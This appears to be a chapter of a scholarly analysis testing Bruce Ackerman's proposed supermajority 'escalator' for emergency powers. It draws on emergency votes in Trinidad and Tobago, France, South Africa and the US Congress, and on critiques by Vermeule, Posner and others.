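Trinidad and Tobago's previous government declared the first emergency on December 30, 2024. Parliament unanimously extended it two weeks later (Jamaica Observer, *T&T Parliament gives nod to extension of state of emergency*, 2025), and it expired in April. Kamla Persad-Bissessar's new government declared another on July 18, 2025, saying that a criminal network operating from the prisons planned to attack officials. The Parliament of Trinidad and Tobago (2025) recorded the first extension as 39 votes to none. The Guardian later wrote that the opposition had abstained, but the government did not have 39 votes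 of its own. The vote on the second extension, three months later, was 27 to 12. The emergency ended on January 31, 2026, after 197 days, and the authorities released 117 detainees, according to ABC Color's *Trinidad y Tobago prorroga por tres meses estado de emergencia* (2026).

Another emergency took effect on March 3 under a new proclamation (Government of Trinidad and Tobago, *Legal Notice No. 50 of 2026*, 2026). The House extended it by 26 to 12 in March (Local 10, *Trinidad and Tobago extends state of emergency for 3 months over crime*, 2026) and by 28 to 12 in June. After the June vote, any further extension would have needed a three-fifths vote in both houses (TTT, *Parliament Approves Three-Month Extension Of State Of Emergency*). The government ended the emergency on September 17, after 198 days.

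So two emergencies in a row ended almost exactly when extending them would have required the Senate's agreement. Persad-Bissessar told Parliament that the threats behind the emergency had been "substantially reduced", which may be true, but the near-identical lengths are easier to explain by a vote she would probably have lost. In January, shortly before the second emergency expired, the government had sought a three-fifths vote in the Senate for a bill creating special security zones. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported 15 votes for, 14 against and one abstention, with no independent senator in favor.

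The threshold seems to have worked, but the government found an easy way around it. In October Jeremie had said an emergency in February 2026 would need the special majority. The government waited until March and issued a new proclamation, which reset the count, so a simple majority was enough again. Jamaica Gleaner's *Trinidad and Tobago ends long state of emergency* (2026) counts roughly 16 months under emergency out of 20 and describes the whole period as one emergency. The opposition leader, Pennelope Beckles, objected to what she called its normalisation, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *SoE extended to September after midnight vote*. Ackerman's footnote on new declarations addresses this use of a new proclamation by keeping the threshold high for months after an emergency expires. Under such a rule, the March emergency would have needed the votes of four independent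 senators from the start. Without one, the prime minister can do the same again, and Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Trinité-et-Tobago : le Premier ministre avertit qu'un nouvel état d'urgence est possible* reported that she will not hesitate to declare another emergency if serious threats return.

Ackerman's timetable would also have ended the emergency of July 2025 before its actual end on January 31, 2026. On his shortest schedule, the 60 percent vote would have fallen due around September 25 and the 70 percent vote around November 25. The government held 28 of the 41 House seats, or 68.3 percent, so it could have passed the September vote alone but would have fallen one vote short in November. If the Senate also had to agree, the emergency would have ended in September unless four independents supported it.

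The counting method could have decided such a vote. In June 2026 one opposition member was absent and the vote was 28 to 12, so exactly 70 percent of the votes cast were in favor. A 70 percent rule that counted only votes cast would have let the emergency continue because of that one absence.

The votes fit part of Ackerman's prediction about dissent. Opposition members who had supported the emergency in July 2025 were voting against it by October. But they changed their votes as a party, and the government's majority in the House held every time. Senators who owed their seats to neither party provided the check, and few legislatures have such members.

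### Getting the powers another way

Displacement occurs when a government uses a laxer legal power to avoid the rules of the formal state of emergency. An escalator probably makes displacement more attractive, since each step makes the formal emergency harder to extend.

Trinidad and Tobago supplied an example within days. The House passed a Special Operations Bill on September 19, 2026, after more than 13 hours of debate. According to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Chambre des représentants de Trinité-et-Tobago adopte le projet de loi*, it lets the authorities close off areas, impose curfews and, in specified circumstances, search without a warrant. January's bill had needed a three-fifths majority because it openly overrode constitutional rights. The September bill did not claim to do so and needed only a simple majority. Jeremie accepted that it might encroach on liberty, privacy and freedom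 of movement, but argued that any interference would be proportionate. In the Senate, all nine independents and the six opposition members voted against it, and the presiding officer broke the 15–15 tie in the government's favor, as the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Mark mum on casting deciding vote for Special Ops Bill* (2026) reported. The bill therefore passed with the support of 52 percent of the chamber, while extending the emergency would have required 60 percent.

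The new powers are weaker than the old ones. A judicial officer must authorize detention, for 48 hours at most, before a High Court judge can extend it. Jeremie conceded that a law passed by simple majority would be harder to defend in court, so the threshold may have pushed the government to accept more judicial control. On the other hand, the judge can extend detention without charge, and the law lasts two years without a renewal vote, far longer than any of the three emergencies. ABC Color's *Trinidad y Tobago aprueba Ley de Operaciones Especiales* (2026) reports that the prime minister presented the law as a permanent legal framework. Normalization could happen this way even if the escalator works, with the emergency ending on time but some of its powers continuing in ordinary law.

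South Africa's response to COVID-19 was displacement on a much larger scale. On March 15, 2020, the government declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act, an ordinary statute of 2002. Such a declaration lasts three months, and a minister can then extend it by one month at a time through a notice in the official gazette. The minister responsible, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, extended it 22 times before the government ended it in April 2022. For the first five weeks of lockdown, most South Africans could leave home only for essentials such as food and medical care.

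An emergency declared under section 37 on the same day would have needed a majority vote in the National Assembly by April 5, 2020, and then seven votes of 60 percent to last as long. The ANC held 230 seats at the time, so it would have needed at least ten votes from other parties for each of those seven. Nothing suggests that the government chose the disaster law to avoid these votes, and that law fits an epidemic well, but it required only a minister's signature in place of all eight.

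The South African government had a reasonable legal defense for using the disaster law instead of declaring a state of emergency. A state of emergency allows the state to suspend some rights, while under the disaster law the whole bill of rights stays in force and courts can strike down any restriction that goes too far. The Freedom Front Plus, a small opposition party, argued that restrictions on this scale required a state of emergency under section 37 of the constitution, but the High Court rejected the argument in July 2020. Ackerman had expected judges to recognize such moves as attempts to evade a careful emergency law, but in this case they saw the disaster law as a lawful alternative.

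David Cole made the general objection in The New York Review of Books in 2006, writing that Ackerman's plan would not stop officials from claiming extraordinary powers under "other legal authorities". Twelve days after September 11, President Bush declared a state of emergency under the National Emergencies Act and used it to freeze the assets of people he labelled terrorists, without charges or hearings. Having those powers did not keep his administration from wiretapping without warrants, holding prisoners indefinitely without outside contact, or torturing them. Cole argued that an emergency and a war can exist at the same time, so limits on emergency powers leave war powers untouched. The later cases suggest that his objection applies more broadly, because the governments of South Africa and Trinidad and Tobago had no war to invoke and got the powers they wanted through ordinary legislation.

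This seems to me the most damaging practical evidence against the escalator, because a well-designed threshold doesn't fix the problem. A constitution would also have to specify which powers are available only in a state of emergency, and courts would have to enforce that limit. Ackerman hopes that declaring an emergency would reduce the need for other routes. That may be true in the first weeks, but it is much less plausible at the 80 percent stage, when the declared emergency is about to lapse.

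### The French extensions, 2015 to 2017

France declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government could maintain it for 12 days. Each extension after that required an ordinary law, and Parliament passed six. Emergency powers included house arrest on a minister's order and searches without a judge's warrant. By July 2016 the police had raided almost 3,600 homes, and four or five of the raids had led to a terrorism-related judicial investigation.

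The table treats each extension as one step on the escalator and leaves out abstentions. The National Assembly has 577 members.

| Vote | For–against | Share of votes cast | Share of all members | Share needed | Renewed on votes cast? | Renewed on all members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551–6 | 98.9% | 95.5% | Majority | Yes | Yes |
| February 2016 | 212–31 | 87.2% | 36.7% | 60% | Yes | No |
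| May 2016 | 46–20 | 69.7% | 8.0% | 70% | No | No |
| July 2016 | 489–26 | 95.0% | 84.7% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| December 2016 | 288–32 | 90.0% | 49.9% | 80% | Yes | No |
| July 2017 | 137–13 | 91.3% | 23.7% | 80% | Yes | No |

If the required supermajority were counted as a share of all members, the emergency would have ended in February 2016. Counted as a share of votes cast, it would have ended in May 2016, by one vote. Neither result means much, because both reflect low attendance. The government needed only a majority of the members present, so it had no reason to call in its absent members. In the Senate, where one senator can cast the votes of a whole party group, the second extension passed by 316 to 28, with 91 percent of all senators in favor.

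In a full National Assembly, 116 votes would block a renewal that required 80 percent, but no extension drew more than 32 votes against. Most of the conservative opposition supported the emergency, with a presidential election due in 2017. Contrary to Ackerman's prediction, the two largest parties agreed on it for more than a year and a half.

Ackerman allowed for repeated attacks, and France had them. On July 14, 2016, President François Hollande said that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week the National Assembly voted 489 to 26 to extend the emergency for another six months. An escalator might have ended the emergency in the spring, when attendance and interest were low, but it would not have prevented a new one in July.

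Requiring a supermajority of all members, not just of those voting, could still have mattered in quieter months. In December 2016 about 250 members took no part in the vote. Some may have had doubts they did not want to put on record, and under a membership rule they could have helped end the emergency by staying away. Ackerman's argument about giving legislators a decent excuse is stronger if absence counts as a no.

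France ended the emergency on November 1, 2017, after passing a counterterrorism law that moved versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. The Assembly approved that law by 415 to 127, or 77 percent of the votes cast. The permanent law met far more opposition than any of the temporary extensions, and it would have failed an 80 percent test had one applied. But many of the 127 were conservatives who thought the law too weak, so the vote isn't evidence of a hidden bloc of civil libertarians.

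### The PATRIOT Act and its renewals

The USA PATRIOT Act was an ordinary statute that expanded surveillance and police powers, with expiry dates on some of its provisions. Congress voted on it repeatedly, and those votes are the closest American record of how support for such powers changes over time.

| Vote | For–against | Share of votes cast | Share of all members | Highest threshold met on votes cast | Highest threshold met on all members |
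|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, October 2001 | 357–66 | 84.4% | 82.1% | 80% | 80% |
| Senate, October 2001 | 98–1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 80% | 80% |
| House, December 2005 | 251–174 | 59.1% | 57.7% | Majority | Majority |
| Senate, March 2006 | 89–10 | 89.9% | 89.0% | 80% | 80% |
| House, May 2011 | 250–153 | 62.0% | 57.5% | 60% | Majority |
| Senate, May 2011 | 72–23 | 75.8% | 72.0% | 70% | 70% |

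Six weeks after the attacks, both houses would have met even the 80 percent requirement, though the House would have done so by only nine votes if the threshold were a share of all members. Four years later, the House vote fell short of 60 percent. Since both houses would have to agree, any of the escalator's supermajority requirements would have ended the powers at the first renewal. This supports Ackerman's belief that dissent returns, but it doesn't show how fast, because Congress held no renewal vote in the months when his 60, 70 and 80 percent votes would have fallen. Some members may also have voted against the 2005 bill because it made most of the provisions permanent, and might have accepted another two months.

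The bill to renew the Patriot Act did face a 60 percent threshold in the Senate in December 2005, because ending debate took 60 votes. The vote to end debate failed, 52 to 47, on the day *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping. Congress then extended the old provisions for a few weeks at a time while negotiators added modest protections, and in March the Senate passed the bill 89 to 10. The minority used its veto to bargain, and the powers never lapsed. Ackerman's escalator could easily produce a similar deal at 60 or 70 percent. At 80 percent the minority would have more bargaining power, though it might still accept concessions rather than take the blame for ending the powers.

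All these calculations assume that legislators would have voted the same way under a different rule, and they might not have. Opponents may be more willing to vote no when they can win, but supporters may also attend in greater numbers when the outcome is in doubt, and party leaders would push harder.

One pair of votes offers a little evidence on this. On February 8, 2011, Republican leaders brought a short extension of three expiring surveillance powers to the House under a fast procedure that requires two thirds of the votes cast. It failed 277 to 148, seven votes short. Six days later they brought it back under the ordinary rules, and it passed 275 to 144. Opposition barely changed, even though it was large enough to block the extension under the first procedure but not under the second. However, the leaders had not expected the first vote to fail, so many of the 148 probably did not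 know that they would block the extension.

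## Could a legislature adopt the escalator and keep to it?

The French and American votes took place under ordinary rules. To benefit from the escalator, a legislature would have to adopt it and then obey it when most of its members wanted to continue the emergency. Ackerman thought this was possible even in the United States.

### A statute instead of an amendment

An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Ackerman noted that far less controversial proposals regularly fail, and he thought his own had no chance as an amendment. He therefore proposed a framework statute, an ordinary law that sets lasting rules for how the branches of government use a power. His model was the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. The framers did not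 foresee a large federal bureaucracy, so Congress wrote the missing rules, and judges came to treat them almost as part of the Constitution.

Ackerman also meant the statute as a bargain, which he called a tragic compromise. The president would gain the power to hold suspects for 45 or 60 days without the usual protection of habeas corpus. In return, civil libertarians would get the escalator, compensation for innocent detainees and a guarantee of decent treatment.

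A statute is easier to pass and to repeal than a constitutional amendment. The escalators in South Africa, Kenya and Trinidad and Tobago are in constitutions that a simple majority cannot change, so their history provides little evidence of whether a legislature would keep to a rule that it could repeal by simple majority.

### The National Emergencies Act

Better evidence comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the framework statute for emergencies that Congress already has. From the Great Depression through the Cold War, Congress passed at least 470 laws giving the president emergency powers. Presidents declared emergencies and left them open, and President Truman's 1950 declaration for the Korean War later served as the legal basis for an embargo on Cuba. The Act, passed after the Watergate scandal, ended the existing emergencies and set common procedures for new ones. A president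 must publish each declaration, name the statutes he intends to use, and report to Congress on his orders and spending.

The act still lets the president declare an emergency alone. The emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, which presidents routinely do. A letter from the watchdog group POGO, *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*, reported 34 emergencies in effect, some decades old. Congress skipped the six-monthly reviews the act requires, and courts found no remedy for its failure to meet. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, read the requirement as giving members only a chance to force a vote.

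As first passed, the act gave Congress a workable way to end an emergency. Simple majorities in both houses could do it by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in immigration law, which let one house of Congress cancel the government's decision not to deport someone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

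Since then, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has in practice required a two-thirds vote in both houses. A president who has the support of 34 senators can continue an emergency for as long as he is in office. Ackerman predicted that Congress would never override a president's veto during a crisis, and that even if it did, the president could proclaim a new emergency.

Congress first tested this in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House passed a resolution to end the emergency by 245 to 182, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed it, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged the courts to step in, arguing that Congress's control over spending should not depend on its ability to defeat a veto.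 A joint resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023 because President Biden signed it.

### The tariff emergencies of 2025

The worst case for the act came when a president used emergency powers to impose tariffs, which Congress does routinely. In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies that were mainly about illicit drugs and imposed tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and imposed tariffs on most of the world. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president regulate or block foreign transactions in an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), no president had used that law for tariffs before.

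The Senate, which the president's party controlled, voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. In October it voted again to end that emergency, by 50 to 46, and to end those behind the Brazilian tariffs, by 52 to 48, and the worldwide tariffs, by 51 to 47. In the House, Republican leaders blocked such votes for most of a year. The National Emergencies Act requires a committee to report a resolution to end an emergency within fifteen calendar days, so the House adopted rules that kept the days from counting toward that deadline. When the block failed in February 2026, the House voted 219 to 211 against the Canadian emergency. A majority of each house had now voted against it, but neither majority was close to two thirds.

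Congress could not end the tariffs, but on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize them. The Court interpreted the word "regulate" and left alone the president's judgment that the emergencies existed. Lower courts had ruled the same way in 2025, but they paused their decisions during the appeals, so the government collected the tariffs for about a year. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* puts the total at more than $130 billion.

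A brief in the case by the law professor Vikram Amar and the former Republican congressman Mickey Edwards (Amar and Edwards (2025)) argued that broad grants of power to the president are a special danger because the veto makes them so hard to take back. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed in a concurring opinion, excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). He wrote that once the Court reads a doubtful law as giving the president a power, that power may be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve."

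### The reform bills

The reform with the most support in Congress would make emergencies expire unless Congress approved them. The ARTICLE ONE Act would set the limit at 30 days, according to Aftergood's *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (2019). The idea is older than the current law, the National Emergencies Act. In 1975 the House rejected an amendment to the draft act that would have required Congress to vote before an emergency could last beyond 30 days.

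The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), requires Congress to approve an emergency by joint resolution within 30 days and again each year. Congress can approve some of the powers the president asks for and reject others, which Ackerman's scheme does not provide for. If Congress withholds approval, the president cannot declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of his term. This rule would have blocked the repeat proclamation in Trinidad and Tobago. The bill also limits debate in the Senate, so a minority could not defeat an approval resolution by delay.

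The table shows how many votes would end an emergency that the president wants to keep, if every member votes and the vice president does not break a tie.

| Rule | When Congress must vote | Votes that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 version | Never | 51 senators and 218 representatives |
| National Emergencies Act since 1985 | Never | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
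| ARTICLE ONE Act | After 30 days, then yearly | 50 senators or 218 representatives |
| Escalator, first vote | After one or two weeks | 50 senators or 218 representatives |
| Escalator, 80 percent stage | Every two months | 21 senators or 88 representatives |

The bill includes only what would be the first step of the escalator, with a longer period for the president to act alone and renewals every year instead of every two months. A president whose party holds both houses could probably keep renewing an emergency for years, as Israeli governments have. Still, the change would matter, since an approval resolution for the Canadian tariff emergency would presumably have failed in the Senate in the spring of 2025, when 51 senators were willing to vote to end the emergency.

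But the bill would probably not have applied to that emergency. It keeps the old rules for any emergency that relies only on IEEPA, the law Trump used for the tariffs and presidents have used for most sanctions. The Niskanen Center defended this exemption, arguing that IEEPA raises special issues that need a separate bill.

Even this modest reform has not passed. A Senate committee approved a version 12 to 2 in July 2019. Congress Docket's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2023) shows that the House version introduced in 2023 cleared a committee in September 2024 but never reached the floor. The sponsors reintroduced it on August 20, 2026 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026)). A separate bill would add a five-year limit on emergencies, but Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*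 (2025) shows no progress since its referral to committees in June 2025. None of these bills raises the required majority over time.

### May one Congress require supermajorities of the next?

Putting the escalator's supermajority rules in a statute raises a legal question that the reform bills avoid, which is whether one Congress can require a later one to reach 60, 70 or 80 percent to continue an emergency. An attempt by one legislature to make its rules hard for a later one to change is called legislative entrenchment. Ackerman saw no difficulty in making an emergency lapse after two months, because Congress often gives its laws an expiry date.

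The framers assumed that bills would pass by simple majority, but the Constitution does not say so. It lists special cases that need more than a simple majority, such as treaties, veto overrides and the removal of an impeached president. Ackerman counts seven in the original text and two in the amendments. One can read the list as complete, or as leaving room for Congress to add to it.

Ackerman generally reads the Constitution's list of supermajority requirements as complete. In the mid-1990s, House Republicans under Newt Gingrich adopted a rule that required a 60 percent vote to raise income tax rates. Ackerman organized an open letter against it, which sixteen other law professors endorsed, and served as counsel when members of the House sued. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Skaggs v. Carle*, in 1997. It held that the members had not shown an injury, partly because a simple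 majority could still waive the rule. One judge dissented and would have struck the rule down.

Ackerman therefore needed a reason to treat an escalator for emergencies differently from a supermajority rule for taxes, and he found it in habeas corpus. The Constitution expects Congress to use its taxing power all the time, but lets it suspend habeas corpus only in cases of rebellion or invasion. He argues that a Congress that makes suspension harder to prolong is trying in good faith to respect that limit, rather than just making life difficult for its political opponents. The argument is stronger because terrorism is a borderline case of "invasion" or "rebellion". Ackerman relies here on an 1871 law against the Ku Klux Klan, which treated an armed group's ability to defy the authorities as rebellion even if the group was not trying to replace them. Rising majorities would help to stop Congress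 from applying the two words to more and more doubtful cases.

History gives Ackerman's proposal a little support. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Charles Pinckney proposed that no suspension of habeas corpus last more than twelve months. The final wording omitted the limit, and the surviving notes do not explain why. New York's ratifying convention asked for a six-month limit, and the 1871 law included an expiry date. Ackerman admits that this evidence proves nothing about what the founders intended, and it supports time limits, not supermajorities.

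His distinction seems reasonable for detention but applies to little else. Freezing bank accounts, closing businesses and restricting trade do not suspend habeas corpus, and Congress has broad everyday authority over commerce. If an emergency involved only such powers, Ackerman's own argument about taxes would count against the escalator.

A second problem arises even for detention. Suppose 75 senators and a similar share of the House vote for a renewal that needs 80 percent, and the president signs it. Under the framework, the renewal has failed. But the Court in *Chadha* said Congress makes law through passage by both houses and the president's signature, and a later law normally prevails over an earlier one. A court would have to decide whether to apply the framework or the renewal.

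### Repeal by simple majority

Ackerman concedes that nothing stops a later Congress from repealing the framework. He imagines that Congress passes an Emergencies Act in 2006 and that a terrible disaster strikes in 2020. Once extending the emergency requires 80 percent of the vote, the Senate falls short at 75 to 25, and the majority tries to repeal the act itself. Minow thinks Congress could abandon the supermajority requirement by simple majority just when it was about to apply.

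Ackerman gives three reasons to expect Congress to hesitate before repealing the act. First, Congress would have passed it in calmer times for the declared purpose of controlling panic, so an attack on it would lead the public to ask whether panic had taken over. Some senators willing to vote for two more months of emergency powers would therefore think twice about destroying the framework. Second, each failed repeal attempt would make the act look more like a permanent part of the constitutional order. Third, if repeal succeeded, the Supreme Court would know that Congress had thrown off its own restraints, and should then examine the suspension of habeas corpus much more strictly.

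In practice, repeal would take more than a simple majority in the Senate, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. This rule protects the first supermajority step, because if a renewal fails at the 60 percent stage with 58 senators in favor, those 58 cannot force a vote on repeal. At the later steps, however, a renewal can fail with 60 to 79 votes, which is enough to end debate on repeal. In Ackerman's example, at least 16 of the 75 senators who wanted the emergency to continue would have to oppose repeal for the framework to survive.

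The 21 senators who can block renewal at the last stage keep that power only if a larger group lets them. Against a determined majority, blocking renewal takes 41 senators or half the House. The 70 and 80 percent steps matter only to the extent that some members favor the emergency but care more about keeping the rule.

Some evidence suggests that such members exist. A simple majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote rule for ending debate at any time. Trump repeatedly demanded that Republican senators do so during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, and they declined. But Democrats abolished the rule for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. The 60-vote rule is also easier to keep than an escalator would be, because it gives every senator influence on almost every bill and both parties expect to need it again. An escalator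 would help its users once in a decade or two, when using it is unpopular.

The House's treatment of the tariff emergencies is less encouraging. The majority stopped the clock on the National Emergencies Act with a few lines in procedural resolutions, which provided that certain days would not count as "calendar days". Ackerman expected an attack on the framework to bring a great public debate, but few voters can have noticed this one, since the first resolution also set the terms for a vote on government funding. Mark Tushnet's doubt that emergency clauses restrain anyone therefore applies to numerical limits too, although they looked harder to stretch than words. The ARTICLE ONE Act has the same weakness, since its text acknowledges that either house may change its procedures at any time. An escalator would be somewhat safer, because the emergency would end if the legislature avoided voting.

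The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2002 that Congress may protect a supermajority rule by requiring a supermajority to repeal it. Ackerman admits that this would solve his problem cleanly, but he rejects it as implausible. His own theory of American government depends on the idea that one temporary majority should not bind its successors.

### Vermeule's charge

Vermeule thought the trouble began earlier than repeal. In Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, he argued that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. A proposal defeats itself, in Vermeule's sense, when the motives, beliefs or political opportunities that an author ascribes to people are incompatible with the solution he offers them. Applied to the escalator, with premises taken from Ackerman's own account, the argument goes roughly like this:

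1. After an attack, frightened voters reward politicians who promise harsh measures.
2. Politicians follow that reward, and any who resist look soft on terrorism.
3. Presidents want to keep emergency powers, and they control much of the information about the danger.
4. Congress and the courts mostly defer to the president while the fear lasts.
5. The escalator exists only if Congress passes it, with the president's signature or two thirds of both houses, and it survives only if Congress chooses not to repeal it.

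The politicians described in the first four steps of Ackerman's argument would not do what the fifth step requires. If they would, the danger is smaller than he said, and the country needs the escalator less.

One reply is that the first two premises describe the weeks after an attack. In calm times, legislators can plan for the next crisis without voters demanding action, and neither party knows who will be president when it comes. Ackerman in effect makes this reply, since his hypothetical Congress acts before the disaster. The National Emergencies Act gives it some support. Congress passed the act after Watergate, and President Ford signed it although it limited his own powers.

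This reply is in tension with Ackerman's case against leaving emergencies to judges. If attacks come too often for courts to correct their mistakes, Congress would be short of calm periods too. This does not defeat the reply, because Congress needs only one calm period to pass the statute, while courts would need one after every attack.

The United States has not suffered another attack on the scale of September 11 in the 25 years since, and Congress has not come close to enacting the escalator. Ackerman proposed the statute again in a 2010 book. Eric Posner reviewed the book that year and thought few if any of its reforms were politically realistic (Posner, in *POTUS-phobia*). He believed the public wants a competent president with full access to the office's powers, not a weaker presidency. Tribe and Gudridge had already dismissed the emergency constitution as no more than an interesting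 thought experiment.

Minow thinks inertia and denial work against planning for emergencies at least as strongly as they stop people from writing wills. A legislature may therefore fail to adopt the escalator even in calm times, when legislators can think clearly about emergency powers but have the least reason to spend time on them.

The third premise also holds in calm periods. Presidents want broad powers in quiet years too, and under the Constitution each of them can veto a law that would restrict him. A reform therefore needs either a president willing to limit his own powers or a two-thirds vote in both houses, the same obstacle that has kept emergencies in force since *Chadha*. This part of the objection applies only to systems like the American one. A prime minister's party could pass an escalator in a single vote, though it could repeal it just as easily.

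Vermeule's charge is logically weaker than it looks, because people can behave differently before and after an attack, but it has held up well as a prediction about Congress. The most Congress has done in calm times is pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and even then the House refused to add a required vote after thirty days.

Fear of a particular president might also lead a legislature to act when it would not in calmer times. Literary Hub's *The President Has Too Much Power to Make War*, which proposes a new emergency statute much like Ackerman's, suggests that Trump's conduct may prompt serious members of both parties to act before the next major attack. The 219 to 211 vote in the House shows some movement of this kind, but six Republican votes are far fewer than it takes to override a veto.

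### What *Hamdi* did to the bargain

Ackerman had an answer to why a president would sign the escalator into law. His article appeared in March 2004, while the Supreme Court was considering whether the president could hold American citizens as enemy combatants. In 1971, Congress had repealed a Cold War law that let presidents detain suspected subversives, and had barred the detention of citizens without an act of Congress. President Bush was therefore relying on his constitutional role as commander in chief. If the Court rejected that claim, Ackerman reasoned, Bush would have to ask Congress for detention powers, and Congress could demand the escalator in return.

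Yaser Hamdi was an American citizen captured during the fighting in Afghanistan. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, decided in June 2004, eight of the nine justices rejected the government's position that it could hold him on its word alone, and most commentary treated the case as a defeat for the president. For Ackerman's purposes, the more important holding favored the president. Five justices agreed that Congress had already authorized such detentions when it voted in September 2001 to allow force against those responsible for the attacks. Hamdi was entitled to challenge the facts before a neutral decision-maker, but the president did not need a new statute to hold people like him.

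Justices Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens said the government must put a citizen on trial unless Congress suspends habeas corpus. If the majority had agreed, the president would have had to go to Congress for any power to detain citizens without trial, which would at least have made Ackerman's bargain possible.

José Padilla's case was closer to Ackerman's concern, because federal agents had arrested him in Chicago. The Court dismissed it the same day because his lawyers had filed in the wrong court. According to Minow, while a second petition was on its way to the Supreme Court, the government moved Padilla out of military custody, charged him with conspiring to support terrorists overseas, and argued that his case was moot. It released Hamdi on condition that he go to Saudi Arabia and give up his citizenship. By settling each case before the Court could rule further, the administration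 avoided the clear defeat that would have sent it to Congress.

The Bush administration suffered such a defeat in 2006, on a related question, when the Court held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the military commissions Bush had set up to try prisoners at Guantánamo were unlawful without authority from Congress. The president went back to Congress, as Ackerman had predicted for detention. Within four months Congress passed the Military Commissions Act, by 65 to 34 in the Senate and 250 to 170 in the House. The act authorized the commissions and barred the courts from hearing habeas petitions from foreign detainees. It had no expiry date or escalator, and members voted on it a few weeks before an election. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down the act's limit on habeas corpus.

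The episode fits Vermeule's argument well. The president got most of what he wanted from Congress, and the main correction came from the courts. Ackerman had assumed that when the president needed something from Congress, Congress would ask for something in return.

The tariff ruling of 2026 gave Congress a similar opening, because the Court held that the president lacked a power only Congress could grant. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different statute. But that statute, passed in 1974, limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so Congress kept a modest version of the leverage Ackerman wanted.

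## Speed: what happens before the first vote

Even a legislature that adopted the escalator and obeyed it would have no say in the first week or two of an emergency, when Ackerman lets the executive act alone. Some critics think a legislature is too slow to be useful even after that. Others may worry that by the time it votes, the government will have finished whatever the vote was supposed to control.

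### Are legislatures too slow?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance* that Congress and the courts should largely defer to the president in an emergency. According to the Volokh Conspiracy post *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, they believe that the executive is on average more competent in national security and can act more quickly and decisively. Even when the executive errs, they see little reason to expect legislators or judges to improve matters. Their earlier article *Accommodating Emergencies* describes the view that power should move to the executive during an emergency. In a later book they went further, writing that legislatures "are incapable of supplying the necessary policy adjustments at the necessary pace", as quoted in The Austrian. They borrow this idea from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who claimed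 that legislatures and courts come too late to crises.

Ackerman already concedes much of this, since in his design the legislature decides only whether the powers continue. He also wants judges to stay out at the start, because a country that has just been attacked does not have time for serious judicial review. So the objection succeeds only if a legislature cannot vote yes or no within about a week.

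Several legislatures have done it faster than that.

| Event | What the legislature did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Both houses of Congress authorized military force, September 14 | 3 days |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Congress finished voting on the PATRIOT Act, October 25 | 44 days |
| Paris attacks, November 13, 2015 | The National Assembly and then the Senate extended the emergency, November 19 and 20 | 7 days |
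| Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, February 24, 2022 | Parliament approved martial law, February 24 | Same day |
| Declaration of martial law in South Korea, December 3, 2024 | The National Assembly voted to end it, December 4 | Under 3 hours |

The PATRIOT Act took six weeks because Congress was writing a law of more than 300 pages, whereas the authorization of force had one operative sentence. An escalator's first vote would be closer to the authorization, since the framework would already define the powers and members would only vote yes or no. The French vote is the nearest match, because a 1955 law already set out the emergency powers. Parliament still amended that law that week, removing its press controls among other changes.

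These cases suggest that one week is enough for a legislature that is in session and able to meet. Members can sometimes vote in time even when the executive is trying to stop them. In South Korea, soldiers had entered the parliament building and some members climbed the fence to get in, but 190 of the 300 voted, all of them to end martial law.

Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, compare the aftermath of September 11 with the financial crisis of 2008 and find that Congress gave the executive large new powers both times. These two cases suggest that legislatures act quickly enough when they delegate power to the executive, though a fast vote can still be careless.

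A year earlier, Vermeule's *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* had offered a more complicated account. It disputes the common belief that fear makes legislators grant whatever the executive wants. It finds that in three episodes of lawmaking after the attacks of 2001 and 2005, executives met resistance from both parties and got far less than they asked for. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

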